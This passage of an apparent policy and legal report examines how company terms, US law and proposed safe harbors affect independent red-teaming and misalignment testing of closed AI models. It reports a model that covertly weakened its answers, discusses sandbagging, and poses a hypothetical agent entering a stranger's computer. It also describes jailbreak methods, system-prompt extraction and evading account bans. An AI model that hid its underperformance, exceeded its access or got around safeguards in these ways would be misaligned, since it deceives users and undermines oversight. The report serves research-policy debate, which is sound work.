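API customers have somewhat more protection. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, which it has since updated, OpenAI promised to make reasonable efforts to warn customers before suspending them and to restore access promptly once they had fixed the problem. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms allow suspension if the company "reasonably believes" a customer is breaking its restrictions. None of these clauses makes an exception for good-faith research on the models.

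OpenAI's 2025 business agreement generally ruled out claims for lost profits, except against customers who had broken the restrictions on reverse engineering, competing models or bypassing safeguards. It capped most claims at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, so liability for a small research account would usually be low. The cap did not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could have argued that a deliberate jailbreak qualified. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover its losses and legal fees arising from a breach.

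### Why companies restrict testing

Companies write these rules mainly to prevent misuse, not to stop researchers. A request for help with a biological weapon looks much the same whether it comes from a terrorist or from someone checking that the model will refuse. If a company let through everyone who claimed to be testing, malicious users could get past its safeguards by making the same claim.

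AI companies also have evidence that rivals copy their models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. Anthropic objected to the commercial loss and said copied models were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its limits on training.

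This is a good argument against letting anyone train on outputs at that scale. It is a weaker argument against allowing misalignment tests, because few researchers would need anything like the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. But volume alone does not always distinguish testing from training. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and a large automated evaluation could approach that number. Anthropic also relied on other signs, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

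Anthropic named educational accounts and security research programs among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened its checks on them. Honest applicants now have to prove more about themselves, which is understandable given the fraud.

#### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden restriction on work to develop advanced AI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to such requests without telling the user. When the model restricted help with cybersecurity or biology, it openly passed the user to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that enforcing its terms this way would avoid helping "the actors most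 willing to violate these terms".

Researchers and developers, including safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic, objected within hours. The company apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and decided to make the restriction visible.

The restriction was aimed at people building AI systems, but hidden limits would be especially harmful to misalignment research. Some researchers look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. If a company secretly makes its model underperform, an outside researcher who measures the drop cannot tell whether misalignment or company policy caused it. An open refusal would at least let her exclude that run from her results.

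### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) was the first detailed proposal for protecting this work. Its 23 authors included AI researchers and people with experience in security and law. An open letter published with the paper in March 2024 made the same request and already had signatures from more than 100 researchers.

They compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They recorded whether each offered a public programming interface, access to more than a model's final answers, a researcher-access program, a bug bounty and a legal safe harbor. They also checked whether each company disclosed how it enforced its rules, gave suspended users a reason, and let them appeal.

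Only Google and Inflection gave users a justification for enforcement, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This discretion greatly weakens a promise not to sue, because a company is most likely to doubt a researcher's good faith when it dislikes the findings.

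Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and e-mail addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

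The group also reported that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely and that many people tested its models anyway. The group based its account of researchers' behavior on informal discussions among its members and their colleagues, and noted that this sample left out people who had decided not to do such work.

#### Two kinds of protection

The proposal asked companies for two separate commitments, because a researcher whom a company has promised not to sue can still lose her account.

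HackerOne and disclose.io had developed standard terms for security research, including a waiver of conflicting terms of use. The legal safe harbor largely extended those terms to tests of AI models.

Under the newer technical safe harbor, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it had wrongly suspended. It would also review applications for access promptly and independently, offer a transparent appeal, and not limit research because the results might be against its interests.

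In return, researchers would have to stay within the systems the policy covered, avoid disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They would normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Both commitments would cover research on any undesirable behaviour that a company's usage policy bans people from eliciting. Longpre and colleagues widened the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to include safety research in general, so a test for deception or sabotage would qualify even if it revealed no security flaw.

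A company cannot waive the criminal law, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them. The paper called for governments to issue guidance on such testing or, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

#### Keeping misusers out

Protection under the proposed legal safe harbor would depend on what someone had done, and in a dispute she would have to show that she had followed the rules. This is a good answer to the objection that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, because the company could still sue a person who used a model to plan a fraud and called it research.

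Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a company has to decide whether to block someone while the requests are still arriving. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggested two ways to involve people outside the company. Under the first, universities, government bodies or nonprofit organisations would approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so that a company could trace misuse to the organisation that had approved the user and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan had already acted as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's social-media data. The paper proposed starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot through which developers were already donating credits to researchers.

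Under the second option, researchers could begin without approval, and if the company suspended them, they could appeal to an independent reviewer. This would be fairer to people without an institution, but a suspended researcher could lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

Anthropic's later experience with fraudulent accounts makes advance approval look more necessary than it did in 2024, but advance approval also has drawbacks. An organisation that is liable for misuse may approve only safe projects and well-known applicants, and "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" itself warned that companies might choose very few partners or leave out their critics. Special keys would also let a company identify researchers' traffic and treat it differently if it wanted good results, so someone would need to compare the answers with those that ordinary customers receive.

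### What companies have offered since

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and expanded its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper still described the scope as ambiguous. Researchers relying on the safe harbor now also have to consider OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing".

In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws. They asked developers to set up disclosure programs covering a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for those who used them. They also wanted a shared centre to pass reports on to every affected company, because a prompt that gets past one developer's safeguards often works on other developers' models.

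The following January, Davidson and colleagues suggested a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms of service, modelled on academic licences for software and data. It would expressly permit genuine research with appropriate ethical oversight. This would resolve many of the contractual problems without requiring each company to write its own exception. People outside universities might struggle to meet the oversight condition, and permission to do research would not by itself prevent a company from suspending a researcher's account by mistake.

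#### Bounties and disclosure policies

By 2026, OpenAI had a separate bounty for safety problems, including some that a traditional security program might reject. Infosecurity Magazine listed model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning as one example. OpenAI might therefore pay for a report of leaked reasoning even though its usage policy prohibits extracting it. But the category concerns the loss of company secrets, while a researcher might want the reasoning as evidence of deception.

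OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this bounty, although it sometimes invites researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks. It may consider other flaws case by case if they directly harm users and have a specific remedy. Misalignment often has no such remedy. A developer can patch a bug that exposes passwords but may not know how to stop a model from deceiving people in a rare situation.

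OpenAI's policy on assigning public identifiers to flaws in its products also excludes jailbreaks and other model-safety problems, which OpenAI tells people to report through dedicated channels.

Anthropic's disclosure policy fits misalignment testing poorly for another reason. As described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), Anthropic defines good-faith research as testing information systems solely to identify a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do no more than they need to prove that one exists. That limit is sensible when one successful login proves the vulnerability, but researchers need many runs to learn how often a model deceives people and what causes it. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing.

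#### Access by application

Researchers can also apply for permission. OpenAI has a researcher-access program for work on safety and misuse, and a network of outside red-teamers whom it selects and commissions. CyberScoop reported that some members might work as few as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI decides what they test, so the network is more useful for finding problems OpenAI already wants to know about than for checking its claims.

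Anthropic offers verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, whose members can use Claude with adjusted safeguards. Neither is designed for people who want to test Claude for misalignment. Anthropic can authorize a jailbreak, but its usage policy contains no instructions for requesting authorization. Anthropic's service-specific terms also allow it to suspend or modify its trusted-access programs, which would be a serious problem for someone halfway through a long study.

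Such programs give researchers better access than ordinary customers, and written approval protects them better than an argument about what "unsolicited" means. But the developer chooses who may examine its product. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported that some applicants never received a reply, and that many researchers believed knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

#### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

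In January 2026 HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a companion to the standard clause it had published for security research in 2022. It covers research on AI safety and unexpected behaviour as well as security. Companies that adopt it promise, among other things, not to take legal action over such research and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile so that researchers can check for these protections before they begin.

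The terms come close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. But the promises CyberScoop quoted concern legal claims, and a researcher would have to read the full statement to see whether a company had also agreed not to close her account.

CyberScoop's article on the launch named no company that had adopted the safe harbor. It described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping "a tighter grip" on outside research, and neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment. Many of HackerOne's customers build products on other developers' models. Such a customer can adopt the safe harbor and authorize tests of its own chatbot, but it cannot waive the model developer's terms.

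### The European code of practice

The strongest commitments to outside evaluators are in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The chapter applies to the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed must generally have qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff test it. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe and cases where the company looked for suitable evaluators but found none.

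After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. They should also receive the model's written reasoning, if there is any, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Misalignment researchers most often lack these things, and the ordinary terms forbid them from obtaining them on their own. The company may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, which deals with the problem of a model learning the scenario.

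The code also rules out legal and technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, which combines the two safe harbors proposed in 2024. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, much shorter than the 90 days common in security research.

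Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these provisions, and Meta refused to sign. The main limitation is that the promises protect only evaluators whom a company has accepted. Companies must publish their selection criteria, but they still choose the evaluators, and a rejected applicant who tests the model anyway is bound by the same terms as any other customer. The code also does not specify how many evaluators are adequate.

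### State laws in the United States

American states have not gone this far. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten measures in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The measures require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents, and some also require audits. They do not make researchers liable for anything, but they also contain no safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model.

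The review dealt mainly with people who use AI to test other systems and did not cover people who test the AI model itself. A law that imposes duties only on developers is unlikely to give those testers a defence against a developer's contract claim.

Disclose.io also warned that the laws could lead developers to refuse more security-related requests, though it labelled this an inference because no statute requires stricter filters. It reasoned that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests, and that most of the bills give them no reason to check first whether the user has permission to run the test.

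The bills may not be the reason developers refuse such requests. Developers were already refusing them before legislators drafted the bills, which generally cover only incidents involving more than 50 or more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, depending on the bill, or over $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io answered that a developer trying to comply will restrict any capability that could in theory cause such an incident, long before anyone comes near the threshold. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing refusals before and after the laws took effect. If it is right, misalignment researchers would probably notice the effect too, because they often use simulated cyberattacks to see what a model will do.

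The wording of the bills could make some difference to authorized testers. A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing criminals from authorized testers. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization and that impairs data or a system. Developers therefore don't have to plan for authorized tests as a risk under Connecticut's law, but they may still treat a test as misuse and close the tester's account.

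## The request for an AI research exemption, 2023 to 2026

Several months before Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue, the Copyright Office received a petition for a temporary exemption from section 1201 for research on AI models. The exemption would have ruled out one kind of lawsuit. In October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing it, mainly because she did not think the researchers were circumventing anything. Researchers did not get the exemption, but they could now cite an official opinion that much of their work fell outside the statute.

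### From bias to "trustworthiness"

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition in 2023, asking that researchers be allowed to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases", and to share their methods. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in its recommendation that Weiss proposed no wording for the rule, filed nothing in the first round of comments and did not attend the hearing. Other supporters soon took over the request.

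The Hacking Policy Council, founded and coordinated by Harley Geiger, was the most active supporter of the request. HackerOne also filed comments, as did OpenPolicy, a company run by Amit Elazari, the co-founder of disclose.io. They argued that bias was only one of many harmful outputs, and that researchers also needed to test whether models would produce sexual imagery, infringing copies or other "non-security harms". They also wanted the exemption to cover AI systems that do not generate text or images, such as facial recognition.

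Supporters of the request thought the existing exemption for security research left a gap. A researcher who gets a chatbot to discriminate by race has found a serious fault, but not necessarily one that an attacker could use to break into a system.

The council first called this work "AI alignment research", which would have described misalignment testing almost exactly. A group of academics that included Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre preferred "trustworthiness" because they considered it more common and broader. Geiger adopted their word, later explaining that either would have worked but that American and international standards bodies had already defined trustworthiness. The council still listed "other alignment issues" among the topics covered, so tests for deception or sabotage would probably have qualified.

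The council took most of its other conditions from the security exemption. Researchers would have to work on a device they had lawfully acquired, or have the permission of the system's owner or operator. These conditions suit someone testing a camera they bought. Someone who tests ChatGPT without OpenAI's permission meets neither, so the proposed text might not have protected the people who most wanted it.

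### Supporters and opponents

Two days before the hearing, John Lynch, head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section, wrote to the Copyright Office in support of the research. Geiger read parts of the letter aloud at the hearing. The department believed that the Office should exempt good-faith research on "potentially harmful outputs of AI and similar algorithmic systems" and doubted that the security exemption covered it. Senator Mark Warner also wrote to stress the value of the research.

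The opponents the Office listed were ACT, a trade association for app makers; the two organisations that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of film, music, video-game and news companies. None was an AI developer, and they were mostly worried about their own products. Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any device running an AI system might let people break the locks on films.

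The opponents also complained that nobody had identified a lock on an AI model or explained how researchers would break it. In their view, the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Librarian of Congress cannot change. They added that the request was premature because Congress, federal agencies and the Copyright Office itself were still studying AI.

### The hearing of 17 April 2024

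The U.S. Copyright Office held the hearing by video. According to the transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Office lawyer Brandy Karl began by asking the supporters for examples of which copyrighted works they wanted to reach, what protected those works, and how researchers would get around the protection.

Geiger described a researcher studying discrimination who loses her account after sending manipulative prompts. She opens another with a new e-mail address and credit card, and uses software that keeps changing her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection. He argued that she had circumvented the suspension. David Taylor, who represented the DVD licensing body, replied that the only way he knew to circumvent a password was to try one after another until something worked (brute force), a method none of the supporters had proposed.

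An exchange about Blu-ray players probably hurt the supporters' case. Michael Ayers, a lawyer for the Blu-ray licensing body, asked whether the exemption would cover a player that used AI to sharpen low-resolution films. Geiger called this a "terrific example", because a researcher could check whether the tool treated people of different races equally. That research would be reasonable, but his answer confirmed that the exemption could apply to equipment that protects films.

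Kevin Li of NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, then asked whether using a jailbreak prompt to reveal information about an AI system would violate section 1201. Steven Englund, who represented the film, music, game and news companies, said he did not have enough evidence to answer. Taylor said it would not, and compared jailbreaks to video game cheats, which change how a program performs without giving anyone access to it. Ayers was also sceptical that section 1201 applied.

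Geiger said that getting around a guardrail to reach information is circumvention if the information is a protected work. If the Office disagreed, he said, it should "clarify in writing" that this is not circumvention.

Supporters of the exemption had to argue that their own research was probably illegal, since otherwise they did not need an exemption. The opposing lawyers, who usually want a broad reading of section 1201, argued for a narrow one. Taylor's answer would help a researcher facing a lawsuit, but he did not speak for OpenAI or Anthropic, and either could take a different view in court.

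#### The evidence of a chilling effect

Longpre, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how legal fears affected research. He and others in his laboratory had considered testing OpenAI's systems. They read the terms and e-mailed OpenAI but never got a reply. They worried that they could be liable for breaking the terms, and that opening a new account after a suspension might make matters worse.

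Morgan Reed, the president of ACT, was sympathetic and suggested that researchers could solve such problems by contacting people in the industry, including him. Longpre answered that thousands of researchers could not negotiate with companies that might have one or two people reading the e-mails. Geiger added that having to negotiate would make the research less independent.

Englund's more damaging point was that if fear of breaking a company's terms was stopping projects, then "nothing else is going to matter", because the Office could not protect anyone from a contract claim. He had searched the researchers' open letter, which by then had more than 350 signatures, and found no mention of section 1201. Longpre replied that the letter referred to legal reprisals in general because it was written for a wide community. That is a fair explanation, but the supporters had to show that section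 1201 itself was doing harm.

### How the Register narrowed the request

Perlmutter first limited the proposal to what the evidence covered, which was research on generative AI systems that companies offer as an online service, done without the company's permission. The supporters had submitted no examples of research on phones, televisions or disc players. They had cited studies of models that people can download, but none in which section 1201 had caused difficulty. The narrower scope resolved most of the opponents' fears about films and games.

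She also noticed that the borrowed conditions would make the exemption useless if they required the company's permission, because a researcher with permission does not need an exemption.

The Register was more generous about the purpose of the research, accepting "AI trustworthiness research" as a single category and not limiting it to bias. She did so because one study had tried jailbreak prompts on thirteen kinds of forbidden request, including malware, fraud, hate speech and health advice, with much the same methods for each.

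She also thought the research was probably lawful under copyright. If it involved copying that would otherwise infringe, all four factors that courts weigh for fair use would favour the researchers. She did not decide whether copyright protects AI models, or whether customers of an online service gain access to the model itself, since they may deal only with programs that pass messages to and from it.

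### What the Register found was not circumvention

The supporters had named accounts, rate limits and guardrails as measures that they thought section 1201 protected. Perlmutter found that the research they described did not involve circumventing any of them.

#### Accounts

A login page is a standard example of an access control, and breaking through one could violate section 1201. But the researchers were using valid passwords, sometimes on accounts they were not supposed to have. Most federal district courts to consider the question had held that entering a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user has no right to it. In a 2004 case between two data companies, for example, a New York court found that the defendant had gone through the password check in the ordinary way.

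On this reasoning, a suspended researcher does not violate section 1201 by opening a second account or borrowing a colleague's. Perlmutter added in a footnote that she was not endorsing either practice. The researcher may still be in breach of contract, and ignoring a clear letter from the company could create liability under the CFAA.

#### Rate limits

Perlmutter did not think a rate limit was an access control, because an access control requires users to supply something, such as a password, and a rate limit only requires them to stop sending requests for a while.

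The researchers' methods also did not look like circumvention. One was "backoff", in which a program waits longer after each error before trying again. This obeys the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation shows customers how to do it. The Register had less evidence about the other method, changing IP addresses, but she cited a 2016 decision in which a court rejected a section 1201 claim over a website that blocked traffic from certain internet providers. Visitors could still reach the site through other providers, so the block did not effectively control access.

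#### Guardrails

Perlmutter divided guardrails into three types. The first is separate programs that check a prompt before it reaches the model, or check the answer before the user sees it. The second is hidden instructions the company adds to each prompt. The third is training that makes the model less likely to give harmful answers.

She found that none of them was an access control, because users need no password or anything similar to get an answer, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through. The line between permitted and forbidden prompts is also unclear. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though the researchers had not attacked them.

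The argument that the filters are unreliable would not be enough by itself, because courts have applied section 1201 to locks that experts consider weak. A better argument is that guardrails have no key. A company that sells films online gives paying customers a way to unlock them, and people who have not paid must break the lock. An AI company gives no customer a secret that turns a guardrail off. Everyone types prompts into the same box, and the model answers some and refuses others.

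The Register also doubted that a jailbreak prompt bypasses anything in the technical sense. In one example in the evidence, a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered it when the user made it part of a role-play. The user had defeated the purpose of the guardrail, but nothing showed that the system had processed the prompt differently from any other. The example closest to ordinary circumvention was the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that a researcher adds to a forbidden request to make the model comply. The Register thought that even this might not bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded question does.

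She reached a similar view on fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own examples. Researchers had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Because this can also happen by accident, when a customer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose, the safety training is unlikely to count as an effective control.

### Why she blamed the platforms

Perlmutter concluded that the obstacles came from the companies' control over their own services, not from section 1201. Even if the Librarian granted the exemption, a company could still suspend an account, change a model in the middle of a study, or stop showing technical details of its output.

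Perlmutter treated the supporters' own work as evidence that section 1201 was not the obstacle to their research. Longpre and colleagues had asked companies for a separate promise to protect researchers' accounts from suspension, because legal protection would not do so.

NTIA answered part of this argument by pointing out that a person who would risk a breach of contract might still fear section 1201, because its penalties may be higher. If a court counted every jailbreak prompt as an act of circumvention, the minimum statutory damages for a study with 1,000 prompts could be $200,000, while a contract claim might be worth little. But the penalties matter only if section 1201 applies, and Perlmutter thought it probably did not.

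#### The missing evidence

The supporters had submitted studies in which companies made research harder, but none in which a researcher gave something up because of section 1201.

*Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment and ran a smaller test on it instead. This was partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. Perlmutter accepted that the study showed some harm from account bans and rate limits, but the researchers had not written that they would have bypassed those measures if the law had allowed it. They had also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

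Another example was Reid Southen's investigation of Midjourney. After he first reported his results, the company added a warning about legal action to its terms. Midjourney banned his accounts, but he opened new ones and finished the project. Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim. She also wanted to know how the lost subscription fees compared with a normal research budget.

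To support their claim of a general chilling effect, the supporters cited *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which pointed out that security researchers had once needed an exemption and that someone had now petitioned for one on AI bias. Perlmutter did not accept a request for an exemption as proof that it was needed.

She doubted that a company could win a section 1201 claim over this research, so she wanted at least one concrete example of someone the statute had deterred, though she did not insist on a lawsuit or a threatening letter. This standard is hard to meet, as security researchers had found in earlier rounds, and people who drop a project may not know which of several laws deterred them. Still, the supporters had hundreds of signatories they could ask for an example.

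She gave another reason for refusing that did not depend on the evidence of harm. If the Librarian exempted good-faith research, people might conclude that anyone outside the exemption, including an ordinary user, violates section 1201 by rewording a prompt to get past a chatbot's refusal.

### NTIA's disagreement

NTIA sent its views in September 2024 and supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter that opening new accounts and getting around rate limits were not circumvention, but disagreed with her about one use of jailbreak prompts.

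Many companies give a model written instructions, called a system prompt, that users do not see, and train the model not to reveal them. In NTIA's view, a researcher who uses a jailbreak to obtain the system prompt has circumvented a technical measure. Perlmutter replied only that jailbreaks, as the supporters had described them, were unlikely to count as circumvention.

NTIA had the stronger argument. Perlmutter's main argument works well for ordinary answers, which the model writes on request and no one has locked away. But a system prompt already exists, a person may have written it, and the company is trying to keep it from users. It looks more like a protected work behind a barrier, even if the barrier has no key.

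NTIA also proposed dropping the conditions on lawful acquisition and permission, so that the exemption would cover tests of closed models. Perlmutter did not have to decide this but had "significant reservations". No earlier exemption had mainly covered work on other people's servers without a legal right to use them. She mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of answering large numbers of queries, which might make companies less willing to offer free or cheap services. Supporters who return with better evidence will also have to answer these objections.

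As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register of Copyrights to read the security exemption as covering at least some AI research, on the theory that a biased or infringing output is a security flaw. She declined. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and its conditions on acquisition and permission would still have excluded most tests of closed models.

### A denial and a partial win

The Librarian accepted Perlmutter's recommendation, and the Library of Congress (2024) published the final rule on 28 October without an exemption for AI research. Headlines such as *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* accurately reported this outcome.

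But the decision was also a partial win, because Geiger had asked for a written clarification if jailbreaks were not circumvention, and Perlmutter provided one. A university lawyer worried about section 1201 can now read her explanation of why opening new accounts, bypassing rate limits and using jailbreak prompts probably do not violate it.

If sending a jailbreak prompt is not circumvention, researchers are in some respects better off than they would be with an exemption. An exemption would have expired after three years, protected only people who met its conditions, and not covered tools. By the same reasoning, a program that writes jailbreak prompts should not be a circumvention tool, so researchers can share it more safely.

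The opinion also gives researchers less security than an exemption, which they could have pleaded as a defence. Perlmutter was advising the Librarian, so a judge may find her reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it. She qualified most of her findings with words such as "unlikely" and based them on what she called a thin record.

Misalignment researchers have particular reason to be careful about trying to make a model reveal reasoning that a company hides, because OpenAI's terms now forbid such attempts and the supporters' examples did not include them. NTIA's argument about system prompts could also apply to hidden reasoning. A company might struggle to show that copyright protects machine-written text, but Perlmutter did not address the question.

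She also left the companies' terms and the CFAA unchanged. She suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited supporters to try again in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 was causing harm. HackerOne has since tried to protect researchers through contracts instead, with the safe harbor for AI research that CyberScoop covered in January 2026.

### The tenth rulemaking

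The Copyright Office opened the next proceeding on 9 June 2026 and accepted petitions until 24 August. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions. On 28 October it announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing all of them except the exemption for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition that its supporters must make their case again. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep their exemption until October 2030.

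The Office sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions, and the disputed one on medical devices, into ten classes. Its page on the proceeding names only Proposed Class 8, on repairing products that run on software, and does not show whether any of the ten covers AI research.

Supporters of the ten classes must file their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. If one of the classes covers AI research, its supporters can submit up to 25 pages of argument, plus exhibits, and will need to include at least one project that section 1201 stopped. If none does, the deadline for a new petition has passed, and researchers will probably have to wait until 2030 for an exemption.

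## What an independent tester of a closed model risks

A researcher might want to know whether a closed AI model deceives its users or sabotages their work when it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. She has no support from an employer or university and no agreement with the developer. She pays for an ordinary account with API access, builds a simulated office on her own computer, and gives the model a job there.

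Over the next few months she loses her account and opens another, trains a small model on the answers, discovers that the agent has entered a stranger's computer, and publishes her transcripts. The table separates what is mostly settled in American law from what lawyers still argue about. It gives most weight to Ninth Circuit decisions, which bind federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

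| What she does | CFAA | Section 1201 | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary prompts | Largely settled: no violation | No serious claim | Possible breach of OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" |
| Gets past a refusal | Disputed | Unlikely, in the Register's non-binding view | Breach, unless the company gave permission |
| Returns after a suspension | Settled in the western states after a clear personal letter; disputed after an automatic notice | Unlikely: most courts say using a valid password is not circumvention | Clear breach of Anthropic's terms |
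| Trains a small model on the answers | Largely settled: later use is not access | No serious claim | Breach of Anthropic's terms without permission; doubtful under OpenAI's |
| Runs an agent that enters a third party's computer | Disputed: who accessed it, and whether they meant to | Untested | Possible claim by the AI company; usually none by the third party |
| Publishes transcripts | Weak claim, though no appeals court has settled it | Unlikely | Weak claim, unless she promised to keep them confidential |

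### Ordinary prompts

At first the tester does only what any customer can do, logging in with her own password and asking the model to work through a fictional office's e-mail. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) quotes Park and Albert's advice that a researcher does not violate the CFAA if she accesses only what is public or what credentials issued to her allow. Her motive for asking makes no difference after *Van Buren*.

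In the western states, a tester would not be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) merely for breaking the company's terms, because the Ninth Circuit has held that a breach of a website's terms, "without more", cannot create CFAA liability. Elsewhere, a company could still argue that breaking its terms violates the Act, because a footnote in *Van Buren* left open whether limits in contracts count. Federal prosecutors, however, are instructed not to make that argument against customers of a service open to the public.

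The tester does not bypass any access controls, so section 1201 does not apply. OpenAI could still say that the whole project is unsolicited safety testing. She may therefore be in breach of contract from the first day, though she has done nothing close to a crime. The company would probably respond by closing her account.

#### Prompts that get past a refusal

Suppose the agent refuses part of the task and she rewords the request until it complies. Lawyers disagree about whether this can be hacking.

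Before chatbots were in wide use, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) looked at attacks that fool or corrupt machine-learning systems and questioned whether a statute built around access and damage suited them. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that merely testing a system in breach of its terms of service might exceed authorized access, depending on where in the country the case arose. *Van Buren* removed most of that risk the following year, but it created a new uncertainty by making liability depend on which "areas" of a computer a person may enter.

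*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) tries to identify the separate areas of a language model. A typical service puts safety filters and a hidden system prompt between the customer and the model. The customer is clearly allowed to use the text box. It is much less clear whether the hidden instructions and the model behind them are separate areas, like locked folders, or parts of the service she has paid to use.

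Albert and colleagues found support in *Van Buren* for two readings of the offence. Some passages describe it as entering a forbidden part of a computer. On that reading the tester is safe, because she never enters one. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. That may be wrong for other reasons, but the thief has not gone in. Other passages refer to obtaining information "located in particular areas" that are off limits. On that reading, getting forbidden information out could be an offence even if the tester never went in, and a court might treat even a simple safety filter as marking the limit.

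Albert and colleagues conclude that one can reasonably argue that such prompts violate the CFAA, even in good-faith testing, but that the answer is not definite. They also explore a First Amendment defence, which might persuade a judge to read the act narrowly because a prompt is usually a sentence in ordinary language.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) is more sceptical. It gives the example of a user who asks unsuccessfully for a password-cracking tool, then asks for the same tool as an illustration for a cybersecurity class. She has defeated a weak effort to restrict the model, but she has not broken a restriction in code or used a false password, and the paper describes calling this hacking as "a stretch".

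That seems the better view for most misalignment tests. Even the broad reading requires information located somewhere off limits, and an agent's lie to its user does not exist until the model writes it. The argument is stronger if she extracts the system prompt, private training data or reasoning the company hides, since the company already holds these and is keeping them from her.

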